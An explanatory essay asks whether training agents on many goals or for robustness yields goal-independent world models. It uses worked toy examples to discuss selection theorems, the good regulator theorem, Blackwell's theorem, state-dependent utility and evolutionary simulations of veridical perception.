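# Does training on many goals, or for robustness, produce goal-independent world models?

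## What it means for a world model to be independent of goals

A world model is information inside an agent that predicts what the environment will do next, given the current state and an action. The model is goal-independent if its predictions do not change with the agent's goal and it can be used for goals the agent never trained on. Many agents learn only from reward, a number that scores how well they did. This training does not score the agent's beliefs, so its world model may become distorted in ways that earn reward. One proposed fix is to vary the goals or the environment until only an accurate and reusable model performs well throughout. Several recent theorems show that sufficiently competent agents must contain a model of their environment, but the significance of this result depends heavily on what "contain" means.

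### A robot with two ways out of the dock

*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) defines an agent as a system that chooses actions to accomplish a task, the environment as the world or simulator with which the agent interacts, and the environment's state as a description of its configuration at a given moment. For example, a delivery robot might be in one of three states: at the dock, in the workshop or in the yard. It can leave the dock by the ramp or the lift, and neither is reliable.

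| Present state | Action | Chance of workshop next | Chance of yard next | Chance of dock next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Ramp | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dock | Lift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Workshop or yard | Either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table is this environment's transition function, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the true probability of each next state $s'$, given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. It is a fact about the building, whether or not the robot has learned it.

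A policy is a rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. For example, "At the dock, take the ramp" is a policy. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so the same robot takes the ramp when a user asks for the workshop and the lift when they ask for the yard. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes a goal-conditioned policy as $\pi(a \mid h, g)$, the probability of action $a$ given the history $h$ of observations and actions and the task $g$.

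Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. If the goal is to be in the workshop after one move, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.8, and a robot that takes the lift succeeds with probability 0.5. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines regret as the difference, here 0.3. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) divides this difference by the best achievable performance, which gives 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.

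### Predicting change and representing the present

People use "world model" to mean several things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes a model that compresses observations into an understanding of the present situation from one that predicts how the situation will change. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use the first sense. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover an aspect of the world's state from the network's internal activity. They add conditions to rule out trivial cases, but deliberately do not require that the network be able to simulate the results of actions.

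A robot could pass that test with an internal signal that reliably distinguishes the dock from the yard but carries no information about where the ramp leads. The predictive sense matters more for questions about planning, and Richens and colleagues adopt it. They define a world model as any approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition function whose error has a known bound: $|\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) - P(s' \mid s, a)| \le \epsilon$ for every transition.

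Even a perfect transition function can leave out something about how the world works. Suppose ice explains the ramp's failures. Ice covers the ramp on one trip in five, at random, and the robot then always slides into the yard. A warning lamp at the dock lights whenever there is ice. An electrician rewires the lamp so that it stays lit. This is an intervention, an outside change to one variable that leaves the other causal mechanisms as they were. The standard notation is do(lamp = on).

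To predict what happens next, an agent needs a causal model, which is a graph of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached. If the arrow runs from ice to lamp, the joint probability of the two factors into P(ice) × P(lamp | ice). Forcing the lamp on removes only the second factor, so the chance of ice stays at 0.2 and the ramp remains the better route to the workshop. If the arrow ran the other way, the same joint probability would factor into P(lamp) × P(ice | lamp), and forcing the lamp on would always put ice on the ramp. The two graphs fit the old records equally well but lead to different predictions for the rewired dock. A robot that still treats the lit lamp as a sign of ice will switch to the lift and incur a regret of 0.3.

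Richens and Everitt use interventions like the electrician's to represent distribution shift, meaning a change in the environment between training and use. Interventions can't represent every shift, such as the arrival of a new variable, and in their idealised case the agent knows which shift has occurred. A transition function contains some causal information, since taking the ramp instead of the lift is a way of acting on the world. But it does not, in general, show which of two variables at the same moment, such as ice and lamp, influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with changed goals.

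### How beliefs and preferences can mix

Some designers build the world model as a separate component and train it to predict. In *Scaling to Adapt*, a predictor estimates the next observation in compressed form, and a planner uses those estimates to compare actions. The predictor's mistakes show up in its own training error.

End-to-end training on reward offers no such check, because it adjusts all of a network's internal numbers together, in whatever direction raises reward. If the workshop is worth 1 point to the robot, the ramp is worth 0.8 points on average, and a network that has learned this value will choose well. But the value is a probability of 0.8 multiplied by a reward of 1. A probability of 0.4 and a reward of 2 would give the same value, and the robot would move in the same way. *Foresee then Evaluate* (2021) says that the usual practice of estimating such values directly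 from reward leaves the reward signal and the environment's dynamics entangled, and proposes learning the two separately. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) says that, in practice, it is hard to interpret what these agents understand of the world, as opposed to what they value.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) gives an example of this mixture in an agent trained by reward alone in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 as its health rises or falls. Part of the system, the critic, estimates the total future reward from any situation. The researchers edited saved situations one detail at a time and measured how the critic's estimate changed. Collecting a diamond in Crafter requires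 an iron pickaxe, and in 95.61% of cases the critic gave a higher estimate to the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe than to any version lacking one or both. So the critic had learned that the pickaxe matters for collecting diamonds, and was not just responding to the sight of them.

When Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late stages of the game, the late-game inventory lowered the critic's estimate in 89.1% of episode pairs, apparently because a full inventory is a sign that few points remain to be won. A low estimate might therefore mean that the agent expects harm, or only that it has little left to earn. The researchers call what they found a world model, but the predictive definition requires a forecast of the next state for each action, and the experiments show only that the critic's estimate depends on some of the game's rules.

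If training also adjusts the quantities meant to predict the world so that they raise expected reward, it pushes them towards overly optimistic predictions, which is worse than mere blending. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) calls this effect "optimism bias".

### Three claims about one agent

Someone who reports that an agent has learned a goal-independent world model may mean any of three things.

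The weakest claim is that the agent's policy contains the information needed to reconstruct the environment. An outsider could recover it by setting goals and watching the agent's choices. Suppose a user tells the robot to make ten trips by the ramp, and to declare first whether more than seven will end in the workshop. A competent robot declares "more than seven". If the user raises the threshold to eight, it declares "eight or fewer". From these two choices the user can work out that the ramp succeeds with a probability between about 0.74 and 0.84, and longer series of trips would narrow the range. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy encodes a world model. They do not infer that the agent plans with it, or anything deeper about what the agent knows.

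A stronger claim is that the agent stores the information in a separate part that it reuses for every goal. If workers grit the ramp and its success rate rises to 0.95, an agent with one shared estimate can correct it once and behave better under every goal. Finding the information inside the agent is not enough to establish this claim, because, as Li and colleagues point out, a network could hold a model of the world in one group of its internal signals while computing its output entirely from another group. They also allow for "local" models, which operate only on some of the inputs a network receives.

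The remaining claim is that the estimates stay the same when the goal changes. To test this, a researcher would find the robot's internal estimate that the ramp leads to the workshop and compare it when the robot is trying to reach the workshop and when it is trying to reach the yard.

The claim about information can be true of an agent even when the others are false. Suppose an engineer knows the transition function and uses it to compute the best action for every goal on a long but finite list. The engineer stores the answers in a table, with one entry per goal and situation, and erases the probabilities. A robot that runs on this table behaves perfectly, and a user can still recover the ramp's reliability from its declarations, but that figure isn't stored anywhere in the robot. If workers grit the ramp, the engineer must recompute the table goal by goal. Li and colleagues use a similar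 case, a program that predicts every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves, and think it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game.

Now imagine a robot that does hold estimates, but always estimates the chance of success as the square root of the true chance. When its goal is the workshop, it estimates 0.89 for the ramp and 0.71 for the lift, so it takes the ramp. When its goal is the yard, it estimates 0.45 for the ramp and 0.71 for the lift, so it takes the lift. It always chooses correctly, because taking square roots never changes which of two numbers is larger. But its estimate that the ramp leads to the workshop is 0.89 under the first goal and 0.55 (1 − 0.45) under the second, while the true chance is 0.8 under both. Reward cannot correct this distortion, because it depends only on which option the robot chooses.

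Goals may also lead a model to omit details without making it wrong. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) develops a framework in which an agent separates the aspects of experience that matter to its goal from those that don't, and represents the environment accordingly. For example, a robot that only wants to leave the dock could treat the workshop and the yard as a single state, "elsewhere", and still be right about everything it represents. This differs from the square-root robot, which gives different answers to the same question.

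This is harder to check in a real network than in the toy case, because a researcher has to decide which internal quantities are the estimates. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats precisely defining an AI system's goals and beliefs as an open problem for mathematicians. In one of the two formal approaches it develops, a goal is itself a probability distribution, so a researcher who finds probabilities inside an agent could not tell from their form alone whether they describe what the agent expects or what it is aiming for.

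### What a selection theorem proves

The term "selection theorem" comes from *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021), which applied it broadly to results about the kinds of agent that natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favour. Here it means only a proof that any agent performing well enough on a class of tasks must have a certain internal property. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) contrasts this with older results in control theory, which show that an agent can act optimally by using a world model but leave open whether another agent could do equally well without one. Richens and Everitt prove a selection theorem for agents that adapt to a wide range of interventions, and Richens and colleagues prove one for agents competent at many multi-step goals.

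The significance of such a theorem depends on the property it proves. According to Richens and colleagues, the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, proves only that, under strong assumptions, a controller's policy must be deterministic. The theorem is often said to prove that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system, but a policy that performs the same action in every state is deterministic and is not much of a model.

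A selection theorem also does not predict the outcome of training. It implies that an agent has a certain property if its regret is low enough, but a given training method may not produce an agent with regret that low. Training might leave the robot taking the lift whatever the goal, in which case the theorem does not apply to it. Evidence about training has to come from trained agents. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, for example, agents that received only occasional observations developed a predictive model as a side effect of learning the task, though the model covered only the "important" aspects of the environment.

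The robot with the table, the robot with the square roots and a robot that plans with one accurate, shared model all behave identically on the engineer's list of goals. A theorem that assumes only good performance on those goals must therefore hold for all three, so it can prove only what they have in common, which is that their choices contain the information. Proving that an agent has a separate model, or steady estimates, requires a further premise about its memory, its architecture or how it learned. For instance, a network too small to store the table would have to find some other way to succeed.

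Nayebi observes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. For example, a robot whose only task is to reach the workshop in one move just needs to know that the ramp is more likely to get it there than the lift. It would choose the ramp whether it estimated the probabilities of success as 0.8 and 0.5 or as 0.9 and 0.1.

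## Why one goal leaves beliefs open and varied goals fix them

A simple bet shows how wrong an agent's belief can be without hurting its performance on one goal, and how much the same belief hurts performance once the goals vary.

### The adjustable bet

An agent can pay 1 for a draw that wins a prize worth *b* with probability *p* = 0.3, or decline. Paying gains it 0.3*b* − 1 on average, and declining gains it nothing. The agent does not know *p*, so it pays whenever its estimate *q* is greater than 1/*b*.

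Suppose the prize is always 5. Paying is then the right choice, with an average gain of 0.5, and the agent will pay if its estimate is anything above 0.2. An agent that believes 0.6 expects to gain 2 per draw, four times the true figure, but it earns the same 0.5 as an accurate agent, so training that rewards only winnings won't correct its estimate. Training that also scored the agent's forecast of its winnings would detect the gap between 2 and 0.5. Rewarding only winnings is a looser standard than value equivalence, which requires two models to agree on the value of chosen policies. The two agents here make the same choice even though they disagree about its value.

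In the adjustable bet, the prize varies from draw to draw, and the agent sees it before choosing. The accurate agent starts to pay when the prize reaches 1/0.3, or 3.33. The agent that believes 0.6 starts at 1/0.6, or 1.67, so it takes bets it should refuse when the prize is between 1.67 and 3.33.

| Prize | Average gain from paying | Agent that believes 0.3 | Agent that believes 0.6 | Average loss from believing 0.6 |
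|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.55 | Declines | Declines | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | Declines | Pays | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.1 | Declines | Pays | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | Pays | Pays | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | Pays | Pays | 0 |

An observer can also work out the agent's estimate from the switching point, by raising the prize until the agent starts to pay and then dividing 1 by that prize. This relies on the substantial assumption that the agent values the prize at exactly *b*.

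How tightly the bet constrains the belief depends on which prizes come up. If the prizes are only whole numbers from 1 to 5, the best policy is to pay at 4 and 5, and any estimate between 0.25 and 0.33 produces that policy. If the prize can be anything from 1 to 5, with all values equally likely, every error loses something on average, but small errors lose very little. The average loss per bet is (*p*/8)(1/*p* − 1/*q*)², as long as 1/*p* and 1/*q* both lie between 1 and 5. An estimate of 0.6 loses about 0.10 per bet, and an estimate of 0.33 loses about 0.003. A single draw at a prize near 3 either loses 1 or gains about 2, so noticing a loss of 0.003 would take a great many draws. Varied prizes therefore correct large errors much more strongly than small ones.

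### How much one optimal policy reveals

The bet has one unknown probability, but a whole environment may have thousands. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much an optimal policy for a single goal reveals about all of them together. Their environment has *n* states and *m* actions, the goal is to maximise a reward that varies with the state, and the policy assigns one action to each state. They prove that learning which policy is optimal gives exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment.

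The proof is mostly counting. A robot with three places to be and two ways of leaving each, the ramp and the lift, has 2³ = 8 possible policies. If "always take the ramp" is the best policy in a building, swapping what the ramp and the lift do at the dock makes it best to take the lift there and the ramp elsewhere. Swaps like this pair off the buildings that suit one policy with the buildings that suit any other, so each policy is best in an equal share of the possible buildings. Ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possibilities to an eighth, which is 3 bits of information. In general, with *n* places and *m* ways of leaving each, it narrows them to 1/*mⁿ*, which is *n* log *m* bits.

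For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The transition function has 2,000 probabilities, of which 1,900 are free to vary because the 20 for each state and action must add up to 1. The policy therefore supplies about a fortieth of a bit for each free probability. The gap widens as environments grow. With 200 states and 5 actions, the policy carries 464 bits and the transition function has 199,000 free probabilities.

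The calculation assumes that the observer regards every possible transition function as equally likely before seeing the policy. Harwood and colleagues extend it to any other starting assumption that stays the same when the actions are relabeled. Real environments seldom fit such an assumption. An observer who already knows that ramps are usually more reliable than lifts learns less from seeing a robot take the ramp. Such knowledge can only lower the figure, because a policy of this kind is one of *mⁿ* possible tables and so carries at most *n* log *m* bits.

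The same limit shows why the number of goals matters. An optimal policy for a second goal is another table, which adds at most 46 bits. In the environment with 20 states, it would take at least 41 goals to supply even one bit per free probability.

The 46 bits also give little information about how large any particular probability is. They record only which action is best in each state for one reward. Similarly, an agent's willingness to pay for a prize of 5 shows only that *p* is above 0.2. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how the agent holds the information, and they leave nearly optimal, randomised and memory-using policies to future work. Richens and colleagues assume the agent is competent at many multi-step goals, which is enough to determine every transition probability to within a known error.

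### What the good regulator theorem proves

The good regulator theorem seems to show that success at even one goal requires a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that their theorem meant anyone designing a good regulator must make a model, and that a living brain, to the extent that it succeeds as a regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

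Conant and Ashby consider the state of a system, a regulator's action, and an outcome that depends on both. For a heating controller, these might be the weather, the heater's setting and the room's temperature. They call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and it is zero when one outcome is certain.

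Suppose the controller sometimes picks a setting in frosty weather that leads to 18 degrees and sometimes one that leads to 20. One of those temperatures is at least as common as the other over the whole year. If the controller always produced that one in frosty weather, the distribution of temperatures would become more lopsided and its entropy would fall. So a regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It might still choose randomly between two settings that both lead to 20 degrees, but Conant and Ashby treat that as unnecessary complexity. A regulator that avoids it takes exactly one action in each state of the system. Its actions are then a function of the system's states, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

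A constant policy meets this standard. For example, a greenhouse might have a shutter that, when closed, keeps the inside dark in any weather. A regulator that always keeps it closed produces a single outcome, so the entropy is zero, and the regulator satisfies the theorem without a weather sensor. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, doubts that it helps to think of the theorem as a result about models. Low entropy also doesn't make an outcome desirable. Harwood borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F.

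*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) identifies another weakness, which is that the original proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it never has to infer that state. A regulator that merely copied the state to its output would count as a model of the system.

### What to store for an unknown game

Wentworth first changes the regulator so that it receives data about the system's state and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The data matter to this choice only through the posterior, the probability distribution over the system's states that Bayes' rule gives from the data. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, a regulator that doesn't vary its actions needlessly will respond to both in the same way.

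Such a regulator behaves as if it computed the posterior and then acted on it, but a lookup table from readings to actions could behave identically. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a similar result for regulators that minimise entropy, and emphasises that all these theorems are about behaviour and leave the internal structure open.

To draw conclusions about the inside of the regulator, Wentworth gives it information in two rounds. The regulator first receives some data, stores a summary and loses access to the data. It then learns which game it is playing, meaning how well each action scores in each state, and must choose an action using only the summary and the description of the game. The summary must be as small as possible without making the regulator play any game worse. Wentworth proves that, if the set of games is rich enough, two possible sets of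 first-round data produce the same summary exactly when they produce the same posterior. This result is often called the "gooder regulator" theorem.

Suppose a lamp lights up before each draw in the adjustable bet. The chance of winning is 0.3 after a red or amber light and 0.6 after a green one. The agent sees the lamp and leaves itself a note. When it later learns the prize, it has only the note to go on. If the prize is always 5, the agent should pay whatever the lamp showed, so it can leave the note blank. If the prize can also be 2, then when it is 2 the agent should decline after red or amber and pay after green, so the note has to record whether the light was green. Red and amber give the same chance of winning, so the best choice after either is the same for every prize, and the shortest adequate note doesn't distinguish them.

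Wentworth's proof works the same way. When two readings lead to the same posterior, the best strategy is the same in every game, so a summary that distinguished them would be longer than necessary. (Wentworth assumes a single best strategy and sketches why the conclusion holds without this assumption.) When two readings lead to different posteriors, a rich enough set of games includes at least one in which the best play differs. A regulator with the same summary for both would have to play that game the same way after either reading, so it would sometimes play badly.

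Here, "rich enough" means that for any two different posteriors the data can produce, some game has a different best play under each. Any prize between 1.67 and 3.33 separates a posterior of 0.6 from one of 0.3, but separating 0.31 from 0.30 requires a prize between 3.23 and 3.33.

The theorem's conditions are demanding, but part of the result still holds when they fail. Ordinary training does not guarantee the smallest possible summary. A larger summary must still distinguish different posteriors, but it may also contain any amount of other material. An agent that only needs to come close to the best performance can also merge nearly equal posteriors, since confusing 0.30 with 0.33 barely lowers its performance. Wentworth also assumes that the regulator has a separate store and can't return to the original data. The theorem describes what such a store must hold, but gives no reason to think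 that training will create one in a network that lacks it.

Wentworth concludes that the summary itself has to store exactly the posterior, up to a choice of encoding. *Natural Abstraction* (2023) disagrees. In the lamp example, the agent's note could be A after red or amber and B after green. Neither letter contains a probability. The numbers appear only in the rule for using the note, which is to pay above 3.33 on an A and above 1.67 on a B. If green meant a chance of 0.7, the note would stay the same and the rule would change. So the note and the rule together contain the posterior.

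I think this objection is right, and it matters for goal-independence.

The agent writes its note before it learns the prize, so it cannot tailor the note to the game. The rule takes the game as an input, and the theorem allows the rule to apply different probabilities in different games.

### Information that serves every decision-maker

The richest possible set of games contains every decision problem. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for all of them. Blackwell describes a source, or "experiment", by the probability of each signal it can give in each state of the world. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* presents the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions on two sources, A and B:

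- Every decision-maker can do at least as well with A as with B.
- Someone who has A's signal can reproduce B's by adding random noise, which makes B a "garbling" of A.
- A reduces uncertainty on average by at least as much as B, on every concave measure of uncertainty, of which entropy is one.

One QuantEcon example has two equally likely states. A's signal is right 80% of the time and B's is right 60%. Reversing A's signal one time in three makes it exactly as reliable as B's, but no added noise can make B's signal as reliable as A's.

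If the two states are winning and losing the adjustable bet, a single prize can hide this difference. At a prize of 5, neither signal helps, because paying every time is already optimal. At a prize of 2, the average gain is 0.3 from using A's signal and 0.1 from using B's. At 1.5, A's signal is still worth 0.1 and B's is worth nothing.

One direction of the proof is easy. If B is a garbling of A, someone with A's signal can add the noise and then copy any strategy that works with B. *Natural Abstraction* gives a short geometric argument for the other direction. The results that a decision-maker can achieve with A form a convex set. If B makes possible some result outside that set, a flat surface separates that result from the set, and the surface's slope defines payoffs under which B does better. So if A lacks something that B provides, B always does better in at least one decision problem.

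For an event with two outcomes, the adjustable bet can stand in for every decision problem. QuantEcon notes that, to compare two sources, one need only compare the average of max(*q* − *t*, 0) for every threshold *t* from 0 to 1, where *q* is the posterior. An agent that bets correctly at a prize of *b* expects to gain *b* × max(*q* − 1/*b*, 0), which is the same quantity with *t* = 1/*b*, multiplied by the prize. Covering every threshold requires prizes from 1 upwards without limit. Prizes from 1 to 5 test only the thresholds from 0.2 to 1, so they could not distinguish a belief of 0.1 from a belief of 0.15.

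Blackwell's theorem concerns decision-makers who make the best use of their information. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) considers agents that may distort it. It covers a broad class of rules that distort the correct posterior in a way that does not depend on the signal. Within this class, Bayes' rule is the only one under which extra information never hurts and always helps in at least one decision problem. The second condition excludes agents that ignore all evidence, since they never gain from it. This result supports the case for varied goals, but only against an agent that distorts its beliefs in the same way whatever the goal. It does not rule out the robot that takes square roots, because that robot's distortion changes with its goal.

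### Separating belief from value

To infer an agent's belief from its switching point, we need to know how much the agent values the prize. Decision theorists have long known that this is a problem for Savage's 1954 representation theorem, which seems to show that choices are enough to identify beliefs. Savage considered preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent chooses as though it were maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution.

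But suppose an agent starts paying for the bet when the prize reaches 3.33. It may believe that the chance of winning is 0.3 and value the prize at face value, or it may believe that the chance is 0.6 and value a prize won in this draw at half its face value. Its choices would be the same at every prize in both cases. In the second case, the agent's utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of a consequence depends on the state in which the agent receives it. For example, a bet on a wet summer might pay out in bottled water, which is worth less when the summer is wet.

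The same substitution works for any number of states. Choices depend on the product of the probability *p*(*s*) of each state and the utility *u*(*s*, *c*) of each consequence in that state. Replace *p* with any other distribution *p*′ that gives every state a positive probability, and adjust the utilities to match:

$$p(s)\,u(s,c) = p'(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}\,u(s,c)\right]$$

Every product stays the same, and so does every choice.

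Savage's theorem picks out a single probability distribution only because it rules out such adjustments. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that every model in Savage's framework relies on the convention that an act with the same consequence in every state also has the same utility in every state. No observed choice could refute that convention. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, argues that fully solving the problem of state-dependent utility requires preferences that extend beyond choices. Earlier researchers had also held that the problem is solvable only when the agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, rejects this restriction and argues that some models of belief are less exposed to the problem than others.

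Training on reward has the same problem. The agent that believes the chance of winning is 0.6 and halves the prize earns the maximum reward whatever the prize, so training with varied prizes would not correct its belief. Adding bets that pay out on a losing draw would not help by itself. The agent believes the chance of losing is 0.4 when it is really 0.7, but it could compensate by valuing those prizes at 1.75 times their face value.

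A task can do better by offering the prize without the draw, for example a certain prize of 1.5 for a payment of 1. An agent that halves the value of every prize will decline and forgo a gain of 0.5, so training can correct it. An agent that halves only the prizes from this particular draw will accept, so this task won't correct its error. Varied goals therefore constrain beliefs to the extent that the agent uses the same valuations across tasks.

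An observer who wants to know about the world does not need to separate the agent's beliefs from its values. If an agent bets correctly at every prize and switches at 3.33, the draw must win three times in ten. Richens and colleagues can likewise recover transition probabilities from behaviour because they assume that the agent is competent. They do not assume that it is rational in Savage's sense.

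## Changing goals and the evolution of accurate perception

Natural selection, like training on reward, scores what an organism gains, not what it believes. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and several collaborators argue that selection therefore favours useful perceptions over true ones. In their "interface theory of perception", perceptions are like the icons on a computer desktop, which help the user act while hiding the circuits underneath. Their simulations and theorems mostly consider one goal at a time. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues ran similar simulations with many goals and got the opposite result (*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, 2022).

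This debate is about how an organism perceives its present situation, which is simpler than predicting what will happen next. Both sides count a perception as accurate, or "veridical", if it preserves some structure of the world, such as the order of quantities from small to large.

### A payoff that peaks in the middle

The payoff from a resource can rise with quantity and then fall. Water is an example, because too little kills an animal and so does too much. A payoff function like this is called non-monotonic.

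Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, simulated pairs of animals that take turns to choose among three territories. Each territory holds between 1 and 100 units of a resource, and the payoff peaks at 50. Three kinds of perceiver compete, and each kind's share of the population grows or shrinks with its payoffs:

- The exact perceiver sees every quantity precisely.
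- The order-preserving perceiver sees three colours, which stand for low, middling and high quantities.
- The interface perceiver also sees three colours. One covers the quantities around 50, another covers a band on each side, and the last covers both extremes. It cannot tell a very small quantity from a very large one, but its colours rank territories by payoff.

The table gives each perceiver's average payoff against an interface perceiver.

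| Perceiver | Information is free | Information costs the exact perceiver 10% of its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Order-preserving | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Interface | 61.8 | 61.4 |

When gathering information doesn't reduce payoffs, the exact perceiver drives out the other two. It loses to the interface perceiver only when the deduction for its information exceeds about 4.3% of its payoff. Reading a quantity from 1 to 100 takes about 6.6 bits, compared with about 1.6 for seeing one of three colours. The exact perceiver's disadvantage grows in richer environments, where there is more to read. It loses at a deduction of 2.8% with 30 territories, and at 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory.

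The interface perceiver beats the order-preserving one however large the penalty for using information, because both have three colours and the interface perceiver uses them to mark differences in payoff. So accuracy is harmful in this simulation only when the penalty is large or the perceiver has few categories. Mark and colleagues claim only that selection *can* drive accurate perception to extinction.

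### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues make a more general claim in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They compare two strategies for choosing between things that an organism perceives imperfectly. An organism using the "Truth" strategy estimates the most likely state of the world behind each perception and acts as if that state were certain. An organism using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over every state that could have produced the perception, weighting each state by its probability.

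In their example, an organism chooses between two foods using a signal from each, which we can imagine as a sweet smell and a sharp smell. There are three kinds of food.

| Food | Payoff | Probability given a sweet smell | Probability given a sharp smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The Truth strategy takes the sweet food to be B, worth 4, and the sharp food to be C, worth 3, so it chooses the sweet one. But the sweet food is worth 5 on average and the sharp food 6.6, because a sharp smell is more likely to come from the valuable food A. The Fitness-only strategy does better because it chooses the sharp food.

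Both strategies start from the same accurate probabilities, but the Truth strategy loses because it discards most of them. In the adjustable bet, it would treat a 0.3 chance of winning as a certain loss and decline the bet even for a prize of 5. The example therefore shows that acting only on one's best guess is a mistake, which is compatible with accurate beliefs being useful.

A Fitness-only organism might not hold any probabilities. It could inherit a preference for sharp smells, which would work as long as the payoffs stayed the same. But if foods A and B swapped payoffs, the sweet food would be worth 14.8 on average and the sharp food would still be worth 6.6, so the inherited preference would be wrong. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers changing payoffs, since both strategies face the same payoff function at any moment. This requires the Fitness-only organism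 to choose correctly under each new payoff function. It could do so by storing a separate preference for each one, or by recalculating its averages from the probabilities of A, B and C, which do not depend on its goal. The winner in the theorem may therefore well be an organism with accurate beliefs when payoffs change.

The theorem gives a lower bound on how often Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, across all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities. With *n* possible perceptions, the bound is (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), which is 1/3 for four perceptions and 4/5 for eleven. The proof treats the perceptions the two strategies select as unrelated, and it lets payoffs vary arbitrarily from one state to the next. When similar states have similar payoffs, the payoff of the most likely state is often a fair estimate of the average payoff, so the two strategies should agree more often than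 the bound suggests.

Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, also rely on counting arbitrary payoff functions. They prove that the share of payoff functions that preserve the world's order goes to zero as the number of states grows. For example, if each of 11 quantities has one of 11 payoffs, and at least one has the highest payoff, only about one in 500,000 of the possible functions never changes direction. They conclude that selection almost surely produces inaccurate perceptions.

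This count considers payoff functions one at a time, but several functions can together preserve information that each loses on its own. A symmetrical payoff function that peaks at 50 gives 40 and 60 the same payoff, and one that peaks at 30 gives 20 and 40 the same payoff, but no two quantities have the same payoff under both functions.

### A frog with three goals

Berke and colleagues imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water but that finds the best fly larvae in fresh water. Suppose pools come in four levels of salinity, the frog also hunts shrimp in the saltier pools, and it sees only two colours. An order-preserving frog sees levels 1 and 2 as red and levels 3 and 4 as green. An egg-tuned frog sees levels 2 and 3 as green and levels 1 and 4 as red.

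Each frog comes across two pools with different salinities. It knows its current goal and picks the pool whose colour is better on average for that goal. If the colours don't help, it picks at random.

| Goal | Payoff at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Order-preserving frog's average | Egg-tuned frog's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay eggs | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Eat larvae | 6, 10, 0, 0 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
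| Hunt shrimp | 0, 0, 10, 6 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| All three equally often | | 6.1 | 5.9 |

The egg-tuned frog does much better when laying eggs is the only goal, and it still does better when laying eggs and eating larvae are equally frequent (6.5 against 5.8). With all three goals, the order-preserving frog does better, and no other way of dividing the four levels into two colours beats it. Neighbouring levels tend to have similar payoffs, so a frog that groups neighbours together loses less when its goal changes.

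### Evolution under up to 2,000 goals

The simulations by Berke and colleagues work on the same principle. An agent's perceptual system assigns a colour, red or green, to each of 11 quantities of a resource. Only this assignment evolves. It counts as accurate if the red quantities are all smaller than the green ones, or all larger. About 1% of the possible assignments are accurate, so a random starting population is almost entirely inaccurate.

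Each generation has 1,000 agents, and each agent makes 100 choices. For every choice, the simulation draws a payoff function from a fixed set, and the agent knows which one it is. The agent works out which colour pays more on average and picks a resource of that colour. Agents leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each of an offspring's 11 colours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping. The payoff functions are smooth curves, and the researchers discarded any that only rose or only fell, since these would favour accuracy even with a single goal.

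They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each of nine set sizes. With one payoff function, the most common perceptual system at the end was accurate in 8% of simulations, mostly because some payoff curves happened to be higher at one end. This share rose to 12% with five functions, had passed 50% by 200, and reached 97% with 2,000.

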